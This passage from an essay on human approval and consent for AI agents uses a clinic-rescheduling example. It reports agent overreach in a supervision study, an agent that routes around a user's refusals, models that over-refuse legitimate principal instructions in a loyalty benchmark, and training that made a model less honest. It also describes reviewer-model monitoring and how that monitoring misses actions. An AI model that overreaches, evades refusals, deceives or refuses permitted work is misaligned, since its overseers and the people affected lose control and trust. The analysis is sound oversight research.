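> Run update_booking and send_sms for 37 items? All patients have been notified.
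>
> Approve / Cancel

The manager learns how many records will change but almost nothing about the patients. The one statement about them is false, because three of the 37 patients never received Tuesday's text. She also cannot tell that the three pre-operative assessments will stay on Thursday, so she may send every nurse to the training.

A better screen would be longer:

> You asked: "Clear Thursday for staff training." Your rule: "Never move a pre-operative assessment without the patient's agreement."
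>
> If you approve: 37 patients get a text with a new appointment time, and Thursday closes to new bookings. Three pre-operative assessments stay on Thursday morning and need a nurse. (Read the text / See all 37 changes)
>
> Needs checking: 7 of the 37 are follow-ups. No doctor has confirmed that they can wait.
>
> Other losses: 30 patients wait up to two weeks longer for a routine check, and some may have taken time off work. Two interpreters lose a morning's work. Other people who need an appointment soon will wait longer, because these 37 patients take later slots. We do not know how many.
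>
> Do patients know? 34 received a text on Tuesday saying that their appointment would change. Three did not. We have no record that anyone has agreed to a new time. (See message log)
>
> Can we undo this? We can give patients their Thursday slots back while the day stays closed to new bookings. We cannot recall the texts, and patients may already have changed their plans.
>
> Alternatives: Train on Thursday afternoon only, which moves 18 appointments instead of 37. Choose another day. Leave Thursday as it is.
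>
> Approve all 37 / Approve the 30 routine checks / Ask a doctor about the follow-ups / Change the plan / Refuse

The most serious uncertainty comes before the smaller losses, so a manager who reads only the first half will still see that nobody has checked the follow-ups. The additional buttons let her act on this. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted more options, because they could accept or reject the agent's proposal but not suggest another.

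Suppose the manager asks a doctor, who finds that one follow-up cannot wait. The agent leaves that appointment on Thursday and prepares a new request for the other 36. The manager needs to see the new request before the agent acts on it, because a fourth patient is now coming in on Thursday and the clinic may need a doctor there as well as a nurse.

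## Who should approve, and how often to ask

The manager has now received two requests about the same Thursday, and the agent will probably send more before the week is over. Each request takes some of her time, and research on people who supervise agents suggests that each may also make her less careful with the next.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had reached 97 percent by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

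Even careful approvers can have a high approval rate. If 2 percent of requests deserve refusal, a perfect approver accepts the other 98 percent. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

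Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted people to adopt, and the testers had no projects to lose, so programmers at work may do better. But programmers also say their attention is patchy. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver. These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so the real share who skim could well be higher.

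People pay more attention to some requests than others. In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent at requests they did not expect. Anthropic also found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan suggests that the user read it, though she may have preferred another approach without noticing any danger.

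Under the cost test, requests become less worthwhile as the manager's attention fades. If she catches 60 percent of mistakes, a request that costs £2 is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about £167. That threshold rises to £588 at the testers' early rate of 17 percent and to £2,000 at 5 percent, so asking her about a pre-operative assessment, where the loss is £520, would no longer be worthwhile. A clinic manager may be far more attentive than a paid tester, but the £2 covers only the time she spends on one request, not the damage to her attention. Thirty separate questions about routine checks could cause her to miss the one urgent follow-up.

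### Letting people write rules in advance

An agent can ask less often if the user settles some questions beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

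| How people supervised the agent | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| They wrote rules first, and decided whatever the rules left open | 35 | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, they had to decide on 199 overreach actions during the day, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

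The group with rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreach requests it saw, compared with 40.3 percent for the group that decided everything. Fatigue does not easily explain this difference, because the group with rules saw fewer requests. Yan could not identify the cause. Perhaps a request seems safer to someone who has already set up rules. The comparison is also uneven, because people in the group with rules saw only the actions that their own rules had marked "ask".

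In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1 percent of them, so better detection would not have helped.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it can look like a cautious compromise between the other two options. Every action in the script that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Before the simulated day, participants had also answered questions about particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant's rule later required their approval for an action they had answered "never" to, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

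The study has several weaknesses. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited people only for the group with rules, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the random stage, with the rules group blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action. In the main study, the rules group's difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from model review did not. The study had no ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board, though participants gave informed consent. Nothing real was at stake, and the overreach mostly threatened the participant's own money and privacy, so the study did not test how carefully people approve actions that affect someone else.

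The clinic should write rules that settle cases in advance. "Never move a pre-operative assessment without the patient's agreement" still works when the manager is busy. "Ask me about follow-ups" would leave her with anywhere from seven to forty small decisions on a bad afternoon. "Ask a doctor about follow-ups" would be better, because the manager is not qualified to make those decisions.

The clinic should not let the agent work out such rules from the manager's past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline, and does not show what a person wants. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One of their interviewees refused several requests from an agent. It then stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. If the manager refuses to cancel an appointment, she needs to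 be able to tell the agent whether it may look for another way to free the slot.

### Replacing the approver with a model

Anthropic responded by asking users much less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it considers dangerous or outside what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment with the paid testers, the reviewing model stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

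An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had taken too much initiative, and the reviewing model missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had not found a fix that was worth its side effects.

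The reviewer makes these judgements by comparing the action with the user's messages. Some of its rules protect other people, for instance by stopping an agent from cancelling a computing job that may belong to a colleague. But the patients have sent it no messages, so if the manager had clearly ordered all forty moves, a reviewer of this kind would probably find them authorised. The clinic could use one to catch an agent that closes Friday by mistake, but would still need a person to consider the patients. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

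### The approver's own interest

A programmer who approves a bad command usually has to repair the damage. In the clinic manager's case, the clinic gets its training day, but patients bear much of the burden.

Suppose moving one appointment saves the clinic £30 in overtime but costs it £20 in staff time, and the patient loses £40 in wages. A manager who counts only the clinic's money approves the move, although it costs £60 in total to save £30. She need not be selfish to do this, because the £30 and the £20 are in her budget and she may never hear about the £40.

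The clinic could choose among at least four arrangements:

| Who signs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The principal alone | Knows what the instruction meant and answers for it | Gains from the action |
| An independent reviewer | Gains nothing if the action goes ahead | May know little about the work |
| Two people on the principal's side | The second may catch what the first missed | Both may have the same interest |
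| A representative of the affected people | Knows what they stand to lose | Takes time to consult and may not speak for everyone |

The principal's approval is hard to do without, because someone has to be responsible for closing the clinic. That approval may be enough on its own when an action does little harm to other people.

An independent reviewer corrects for the manager's interest but can have her own bias. If people blame her for a missed operation but nobody thanks her for a successful training day, she has an incentive to refuse anything doubtful. Her independence also depends on who pays her, how they judge her work and whether she can refuse without being penalized.

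A representative might come from one of the patient groups that many British general practices run. They may notice that the clinic's texts are useless to patients without a mobile phone, or that a two-week wait is much worse for people who have already waited two months. Consulting a representative about every changed appointment would be slow, so the clinic would do better to involve the group when it writes its rules. The representative's approval still does not replace a patient's own consent.

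### Does a second signature help?

In theory, a second check can be very effective if the two people work independently. If each catches 60 percent of mistakes, together they catch 84 percent, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. If the second person simply agrees with the first four times out of five, and checks independently the rest of the time, together they catch about 65 percent.

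For a pre-operative assessment with a 2 percent chance of a £520 mistake, an independent second check saves about £2.50, slightly more than the £2 it costs. A second check by someone who mostly agrees with the first person saves about £0.50. The first person may also relax once she knows someone else will look. Two independent checkers who each catch 37 percent of mistakes together catch about as many as one who catches 60 percent.

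The EU AI Act requires a second check in one area, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation that uses a high-risk system for this purpose may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

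The Act's preamble allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. The rule therefore guards mainly against mistaken identity. No one represents the person in the photograph, and the rule does little to restrain an organisation that benefits from acting on the match.

Hospitals have much more experience of double-checking, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed 16 articles and found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. In one trial, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked, or roughly one error fewer for every 1,160 medicines.

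Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) came to a similar conclusion in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. They rated three of the 13 studies they found as good. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. In the studies that recorded how often nurses double-checked, the rate ranged from 52 to 97 percent.

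Only three of the studies reported whether the second nurse worked independently or already knew the first nurse's answer. A nurse who hears "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" is checking less independently than one who calculates the dose herself. The weak results may therefore reflect poor checking more than any flaw in the idea of a second check, though the reviews don't establish this.

Both nurses also want to avoid giving a wrong dose. But two managers who both want the training to go ahead could check the diary perfectly and still give too little weight to the patients' losses. A second signature is more useful when the second person knows something different, wants something different, or answers a different question.

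### Cigna's bulk denials

When a health insurer refuses a claim, the insurer saves money and the patient is left with a bill. Many American states therefore require one of the insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how these reviews worked at Cigna, one of the largest insurers in the country.

Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that did not match the list. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

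Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

The cost test helps explain why Cigna built the system. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so it had been cheaper to pay them without review. Denying claims without review instead shifts the cost of mistakes from the insurer to patients. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. They acknowledged that patients might pay more, and added the nerve test.

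Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previous record of the vitamin D deficiency that the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, a doctor from an outside company read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This is a single case, but the denial was reversed only after someone outside the company reviewed it.

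Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California, alleging that its policies promised that a medical director would make the decision, but that medical directors had no part in reviewing the insurance claims (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). In late March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) connects his decision to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The surviving claims concern unfair competition and breach of fiduciary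 duty, the duty to act in the interests of plan members. Drozd dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

That May, Cigna (2025) answered the complaint, denying that it had broken federal benefits law and that PXDX is an "algorithm". *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that by August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and had yet to file their main argument for representing other policyholders. The California court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, so the legal question remains open. Cigna faces a similar class action in Connecticut.

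If the former employees are right, the people who signed were qualified and had the authority to refuse, but they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it, and little reason to say no. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. A clinic that wants a doctor to protect its patients has to give her the notes and time to read them, and it should not judge her by how many moves she approves.

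The clinic manager will approve thirty routine checks at once. Thirty separate requests would probably make her less careful, so approving in batches was not necessarily the mistake. The difference is what happened before the batch reached the approver. The clinic can have a doctor decide which appointments belong in the batch, keep out any that need individual attention, and make it easy for patients to get a wrong decision changed.

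### Who approves each of the forty moves

The manager can judge whether the clinic should close, who will be on duty and how much inconvenience is reasonable, but not how long a patient can safely wait. The clinic therefore asks a doctor about that and the manager about the rest. The manager may refuse a move that the doctor considers safe, but she may not approve one that the doctor has ruled out.

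For the routine checks, the doctor writes a rule: "These can move by up to two weeks, unless the check monitors a medicine or follows an abnormal result." The agent finds two exceptions, both blood tests that monitor a medicine. The doctor reads those two patients' notes, as she did for the seven follow-ups, where she found one that cannot wait. Reading the nine sets of notes takes her 36 minutes, at four minutes each.

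| Appointments | The doctor's answer | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|
| 28 ordinary routine checks | Can wait up to two weeks under her rule | The manager |
| 2 blood tests | Can wait one week | The manager |
| 6 follow-ups | Can wait, each until a date she gives | The manager |
| 1 follow-up | Cannot wait | Nobody: it stays on Thursday |
| 3 pre-operative assessments | Not yet asked | Nobody yet: they stay on Thursday |

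The agent attaches the doctor's time limits to its new request for the other 36 moves. To move a pre-operative assessment, the clinic would need the doctor's opinion, the patient's agreement and the manager's approval. It should ask the doctor first, to avoid offering the patient a date that could endanger her operation. The hospital's surgical team should also confirm the date, because they know the operating schedule and have nothing to gain from the clinic's training day.

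The doctor also works for the clinic and may want a day without patients. Partly for that reason, the agent should ask her "How long can this patient wait?" before it shows her the new date. If it asked "Is the 24th all right?", the proposed date could sway her answer, just as hearing the dose first can sway a nurse who is meant to check it. If she answers "one week" for a blood test and the agent has proposed a slot nine days later, the agent has to find an earlier one before the manager sees the plan.

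## Asking the affected people themselves

The manager can now approve the 36 moves that the doctor considers safe, but the patients have received only Tuesday's vague text, and four did not receive even that. The clinic could ask each patient before moving an appointment, announce the change and go ahead unless someone objects, or rely on permission that patients gave earlier in general terms. For a plan that affects all forty, the procedures compare roughly as follows:

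| Procedure | Cost | What silence means | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent in advance | About £200 for 40 phone calls, and perhaps a day's delay | No | An action that would otherwise wrong the patient, on the terms she accepted |
| Notice with a right to object | A few pounds for texts, plus staff time for objections | The patient has no objection, or does not know | An action the clinic may already take on its own authority |
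| Standing consent | One question at registration, then a check each time | The earlier answer still applies | Actions of the kind the patient agreed to, until she withdraws or the terms change |

### Individual consent in advance

Someone describes the proposed appointment change to one patient, including what she could lose, answers her questions and gives her time to decide. The clinic records her answer in her own words, with any conditions, and moves the appointment only if she says yes.

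The usual complaint about this procedure is that one refusal can stop everything. Suppose each of the 40 patients agrees with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13 percent

Yet the clinic can expect 40 × 0.95 = 38 patients to agree. For a 50 percent chance of all 40 agreeing, each patient would have to be 98.3 percent likely to say yes. Real patients are not fully independent, since many will like or dislike the new dates for the same reasons. If they all gave the same answer, the chance of all 40 agreeing would be 95 percent.

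The clinic needs every patient to agree only if it cannot divide the action. Staff can train around a few appointments, so the clinic can move 38 appointments and see the other two patients on Thursday if it keeps a room and a nurse available. If it had to shut the whole building to replace the wiring, one refusal would block the work, just as one landowner could block Calabresi and Melamed's park. The manager should therefore check whether the plan really has to be all or nothing, as "Clear Thursday" seemed to be, before deciding that consent is impractical.

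### Notice with a right to object

The order of the steps matters here, because an objection is useful only if it arrives before the change becomes hard to undo:

1. The clinic tells each patient what will change, why, how to object and by when.
2. It checks which messages failed and tries those patients another way.
3. It waits until the deadline.
4. It gives each objection the effect it promised, such as letting the patient keep her slot.
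5. It makes the remaining changes and confirms them.

Suppose 10 percent of patients never see the notice. That was the share of Tuesday's texts that failed, although the log doesn't show whether delivered texts were read. If the clinic skips the second step, it moves four people's appointments without their knowledge. Any of the four could arrive on Thursday to find the clinic closed, or miss the new appointment, even if they would have agreed to the change. Counting only the people who would have objected, on average 0.2 of the four at the same 5 percent refusal rate, therefore understates the problem.

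Silence from the other patients is also hard to interpret. Of the 36 who see the notice, about 1.8 would want to object. If half of those don't get round to it, the clinic hears nothing from about 39 patients, and roughly 5 of them, or one in eight, either never knew about the change or did not want it.

Silence can sometimes express consent. If the chair of a small meeting says "we'll finish at four unless anyone minds", and everyone hears her and could easily object, their silence counts as consent. Manson and O'Neill treat consent as something people communicate, so on their account silence counts only when a person knows about the question, knows how others will interpret her silence, and can easily say no. A text to someone at work may not meet those conditions. Notice is therefore suitable for the routine checks, where the clinic probably has the authority to change the time anyway,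 but not for the three assessments before surgery.

### Standing consent

When a patient registers, the clinic could ask, "May we move a routine appointment by up to two weeks if we give you two days' notice?" Leaving the question blank would not count as agreement. If the patient agrees, the agent would check each move against those limits and tell her whenever it relied on her permission.

The limits must actually restrict what the agent does. On Wednesday, this permission would not cover any of Thursday's appointments, because the clinic could no longer give two days' notice. It would never cover an assessment before surgery.

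Jenkins and colleagues argue that general permission given long ago is poorly suited to agents, because an agent may retry a failed task in ways nobody anticipated. In their example, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address. Withdrawing permission can also fail, because a second agent may act as if it still applied. At the clinic, a patient might tell a receptionist that she no longer wants her appointments moved, while the booking agent keeps using her old answer.

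*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for agents that accept the terms of other online services, describes one way to keep such permissions up to date. Each record of consent refers to an exact version of the terms and can lapse when they change. An agent can accept some terms and dispute others, which blocks only the actions that the disputed terms govern. Before each action, the agent logs the relevant clause and its reasons for going ahead. Kadaboina calls this "proof of adherence", rather than proof that someone once accepted the terms. He had earlier built a system that recorded exactly which terms people had accepted, and found that they spent a median of less than four seconds on the screen.

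The clinic could use the main parts of this with its patients. If it extended its two-week limit to four weeks, every earlier permission would lapse and it would have to ask patients again. The agent's log entry for a moved appointment might read, "Routine check, moved 9 days, limit 14, notice given 3 days before." Since the agent writes the log, someone should occasionally compare it with the bookings.

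### Consent to recording

Several areas of law already deal with a person who uses software that affects someone else, and the best developed is the law on recording conversations. US federal law generally lets one party to a conversation consent to its interception, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. Section 632 of California's Penal Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties, with a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in jail, or both. The section does not apply where people may reasonably expect to be recorded. A separate section requires everyone's consent to record mobile and cordless phone calls, even if the call is not confidential, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)* explains.

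In California, the person an AI agent acts for cannot consent to recording on behalf of everyone else in a meeting. AI notetakers, which join or listen to online meetings and transcribe them, have tested this rule. Justin Brewer had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, but he joined a Zoom meeting where its Notetaker was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. He sued Otter, and the case now has seven plaintiffs, who allege that the company recorded them without everyone's consent and kept the recordings to train its models.

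Otter argued that the Notetaker was an invited participant and acted as the host's recording tool. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee declined to dismiss the main wiretapping claims on that ground, because Otter had allegedly used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. The ruling concerns only whether the plaintiffs' allegations are sufficient. It does not establish any violation, as *When AI Takes Notes* in the National Law Review points out. Another article there, *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, overstates the ruling by presenting it as a holding that Otter is an eavesdropper. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

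Courts have not settled on one test for when a software company counts as an outsider. In a 2025 case about an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone, another judge in the same district adopted a "capability" approach, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). That approach depends on what the company could do with the calls, whereas the Otter ruling relied on what Otter allegedly did. In May, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that many, but not all, recent decisions on such claims had favoured the plaintiffs.

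Newer lawsuits concern the quality of the notice. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She heard that the call would be recorded, but she says nobody told her that another company would receive the recording and use it to improve its AI. If so, any consent she gave by staying on the line covered only the recording. In a case against Granola, whose notetaker does not appear in the meeting, the complaint says that the software can notify other participants but that the customer decides whether it does. People without accounts also cannot opt out of having their words used for training.

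Design can make refusal easier. The law firm MoFo notes that some AI notetakers let only the host or subscriber control the settings, while others let any participant pause or stop the transcription. The second design gives control to the people whose consent California requires.

If an American clinic records its calls to patients as evidence that they agreed to a new appointment date, it might need each patient's consent to the recording as well as to the new date.

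### Calls from an artificial voice

The United States also requires consent before some automated calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated speech counts as an "artificial or prerecorded voice" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use it therefore need the called person's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where another exemption applies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024). The requirement covers informational calls as well as advertising. An American clinic may therefore need a patient's consent before its agent phones her in a synthetic voice, even if the purpose of the call is to ask for her consent.

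Consent to automated calls works like standing consent, since people usually give it before they know what a particular call will be about. An FCC order adopted on 30 September 2026 changes how they can withdraw it. From 25 November, a caller may treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message. As National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* explains, someone who opts out of payment reminders can still receive appointment reminders. Opting out of a marketing message still stops all future automated marketing from that caller.

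The order also makes withdrawal harder in one respect. Callers previously had to accept any reasonable method of opting out, but they may now insist on one or more of three: an automated option during the call, a reply text with a standard word such as "stop", or a designated website or phone number. They must clearly disclose the method in each message. Callers currently have ten business days to honour an opt-out, which is too long to help a patient whose appointment is tomorrow. The FCC is considering further changes, including a shorter deadline.

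The basic rule on AI voices looks stable for now. Cole (2026) reported in *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules* that the FCC said in October that it did not intend to propose an exception for AI-generated political calls before the midterm elections.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require their permission. Kadaboina gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems.

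A patient who learns that the caller is an AI can decide how much to tell it and can ask for a human, but Article 50 does not entitle her to one. The disclosure duty also does not help people the agent affects without contacting them, such as the interpreter who loses a morning's work.

### What the agent should say

A British clinic would probably fall outside these American and European rules, but its agent should still tell patients at least four things when it asks for consent:

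- It is an AI. The patient may assume that a human caller would notice if she sounded confused or worried.
- It is acting for the clinic. Otherwise she may think it is a neutral booking service or works for the hospital.
- What will happen if she agrees, including any effect on her operation.
- Refusing carries no penalty. She should hear exactly what happens if she says no, because "it's up to you" does not tell her whether she will lose her place on the list.

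After checking that it is speaking to the right person, since some patients share a phone, the agent could say:

> I'm an AI assistant calling for your clinic. We'd like to move your assessment from Thursday to Friday at nine, because our staff have training. Our doctor and the hospital say your operation date would stay the same. We'll move the assessment only if you say yes. If you say no, we'll see you on Thursday as planned, and it won't affect your operation or your care. You can also talk to a nurse first.

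Every sentence has to be true. If nobody has asked the hospital, the agent cannot offer the reassurance about the operation, and the clinic is not ready to make the call.

### Loyalty and candour

An agent that speaks for one person to another has reasons to withhold some information. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, published in June 2026, tested how well models do this. In some scenarios, a principal gave the agent private information, and a simulated outsider tried to extract it or win concessions. Other scenarios contained no secrets, so that an agent could not succeed by refusing everything.

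Of the 13 models, nine failed in less than 20 percent of cases, one in 46 percent, and three in 54 to 75 percent. Those three failed mostly because they refused to do things the principal had asked. On the main set of scenarios, they leaked a secret in only 3 percent of cases but failed to follow a legitimate instruction in 67 percent. The better nine leaked a secret in 12 percent and failed to follow an instruction in 14 percent. Neither special instructions nor further training produced a model that did very well on both measures. One of the paper's two authors works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on customers' behalf. The outsiders in the tests were also language models, and newer models have replaced many of those tested.

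In one scenario, a woman wants $15,000 for her used car but would accept $12,000. She tells the agent to keep her minimum secret and not to mention that it is an AI. A buyer has no claim to know the seller's lowest price, and both sides expect some bargaining. But concealing the AI leaves the buyer thinking they are dealing with a person, and in the EU it could defeat the purpose of Article 50.

Training for loyalty may also affect honesty. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Removing that training for Opus 4.8 restored honesty, but the new model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. One company's report about two models does not prove that every loyal agent becomes less honest, but a clinic should be careful about using a negotiating agent to ask for consent.

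The paper's instructions for loyal agents show why. They tell the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger whose claims it cannot verify, and to hold permitted concessions in reserve. That could be good advice for selling a car, where the principal can keep private what they would settle for, but a patient who is asked for consent needs to know that the principal will accept a refusal. Suppose the manager has told the agent that any patient who objects may keep her Thursday slot. A negotiating agent would mention this only if the patient pushed back, and a patient who never heard about the option would think she had no choice.

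Manson and O'Neill's account suggests what the agent should disclose, because what a person needs to know depends on the claim she is giving up. The agent can keep the clinic's overtime budget private, and it must not reveal why another patient has a better slot. It should tell the patient how the change would affect her operation, that she can stay on Thursday, and that it is an AI. If the manager forbids it to mention any of these, the agent should decline to make the request and tell the manager why, because the clinic could not rely on a "yes" given without that information.

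### When a "yes" is not free

A patient can know all of this and still feel unable to refuse. In the definitions Jenkins and colleagues adopt, coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion openly appeals to her ability to deliberate, and manipulation covertly undermines her decision. "Agree to Friday or go to the back of the queue" is coercion if the clinic has no good reason to move her down the list. "Friday is usually quieter" is persuasion if it is true. Waiting to ask until she is anxious about her operation, because anxious patients agree more often, is manipulation.

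Agents make it easier to pressure people by asking them repeatedly. Suppose each message has a 20 percent chance of getting a reluctant patient to agree. After five messages, the chance that she has agreed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, even though the offer has not improved. The clinic could allow one reminder to someone who has not answered and none to someone who has refused, unless the offer changes.

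People can feel pressure to agree to a request from someone they depend on, even without a threat. Suppose the training needs four of the clinic's six receptionists to give up a day off, and the manager, who writes their references and decides their shifts, has the agent ask them. A receptionist may say yes because she worries about being the only one who refused, even if the manager would never hold it against her. An assurance that refusing carries no penalty is less convincing when the manager could impose one later without giving a reason.

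The agent could help here by keeping refusals from the manager. It asks all six receptionists privately, chooses four at random if more than four agree, and gives her only the names of those who will come in. She cannot tell whether the other two refused or were not needed. If fewer than four agree, the agent reports only that there are not enough volunteers. This protects the receptionists only if the manager cannot read the agent's messages, and they need to know before they answer whether she can.

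If their contracts let the manager require the extra day, she should say so and follow any rules on notice and pay. Asking for consent would be misleading if she intends to override a refusal. If she cannot require the extra day and cannot make it safe to refuse, a "yes" is weak evidence of consent, and she should find another way to staff the training.

The patients depend on the clinic too, particularly the three awaiting surgery. A nurse with no stake in the training would be a better person to call them than the manager. Before asking the question, she should tell them that their operation does not depend on their answer.

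### Asking Thursday's patients

On Wednesday afternoon, the doctor and the hospital's surgical team confirm that all three assessments could move to Friday without affecting the operations. The manager approves an offer to those three patients and a notice to the other 36. A doctor and a nurse will be at the clinic on Thursday morning anyway, so anyone who objects to the notice can keep a slot that morning. Because Thursday is closed to new bookings, the clinic can accept objections until it opens that day.

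At the rates assumed earlier, the clinic should expect one or two objections and three or four people who do not see the notice. Staff phone anyone whose text fails. Patients they cannot reach, or who cannot decide for themselves, need a different procedure.

The nurse phones the three surgical patients. If each is 95 percent likely to agree, the chance that all three do is about 86 percent, but the clinic does not need all three to agree because it can leave any assessment on its current day. By five o'clock, two patients have agreed to Friday, and the nurse has written down their words. The third, whose text failed on Tuesday, has not answered her phone, so her assessment stays on Thursday.

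## Acting when the affected people cannot all be asked

The surgical patient has not answered her phone, and the clinic also cannot ask one of the 36 patients who received the notice, an elderly man with dementia. He is due for a follow-up, and his daughter has taken Thursday off to drive him there. He cannot understand the notice, so a right to object is no use to him.

When people cannot answer for themselves, someone with authority may be able to decide for them, or the affected group may decide together. An independent committee can also review the plan, or the agent can try to work out what people would have agreed to.

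### Permission from a proxy

Proxy consent is permission given by someone entitled to decide for the affected person. A person who cannot decide still has claims and interests, and someone who knows her and is loyal to her will usually protect them better than an organisation that wants to act. In US research, proxy consent is the normal alternative to the person's own consent. HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* say that investigators need permission from the research subject or her legally authorised representative, unless the study is exempt or a waiver applies.

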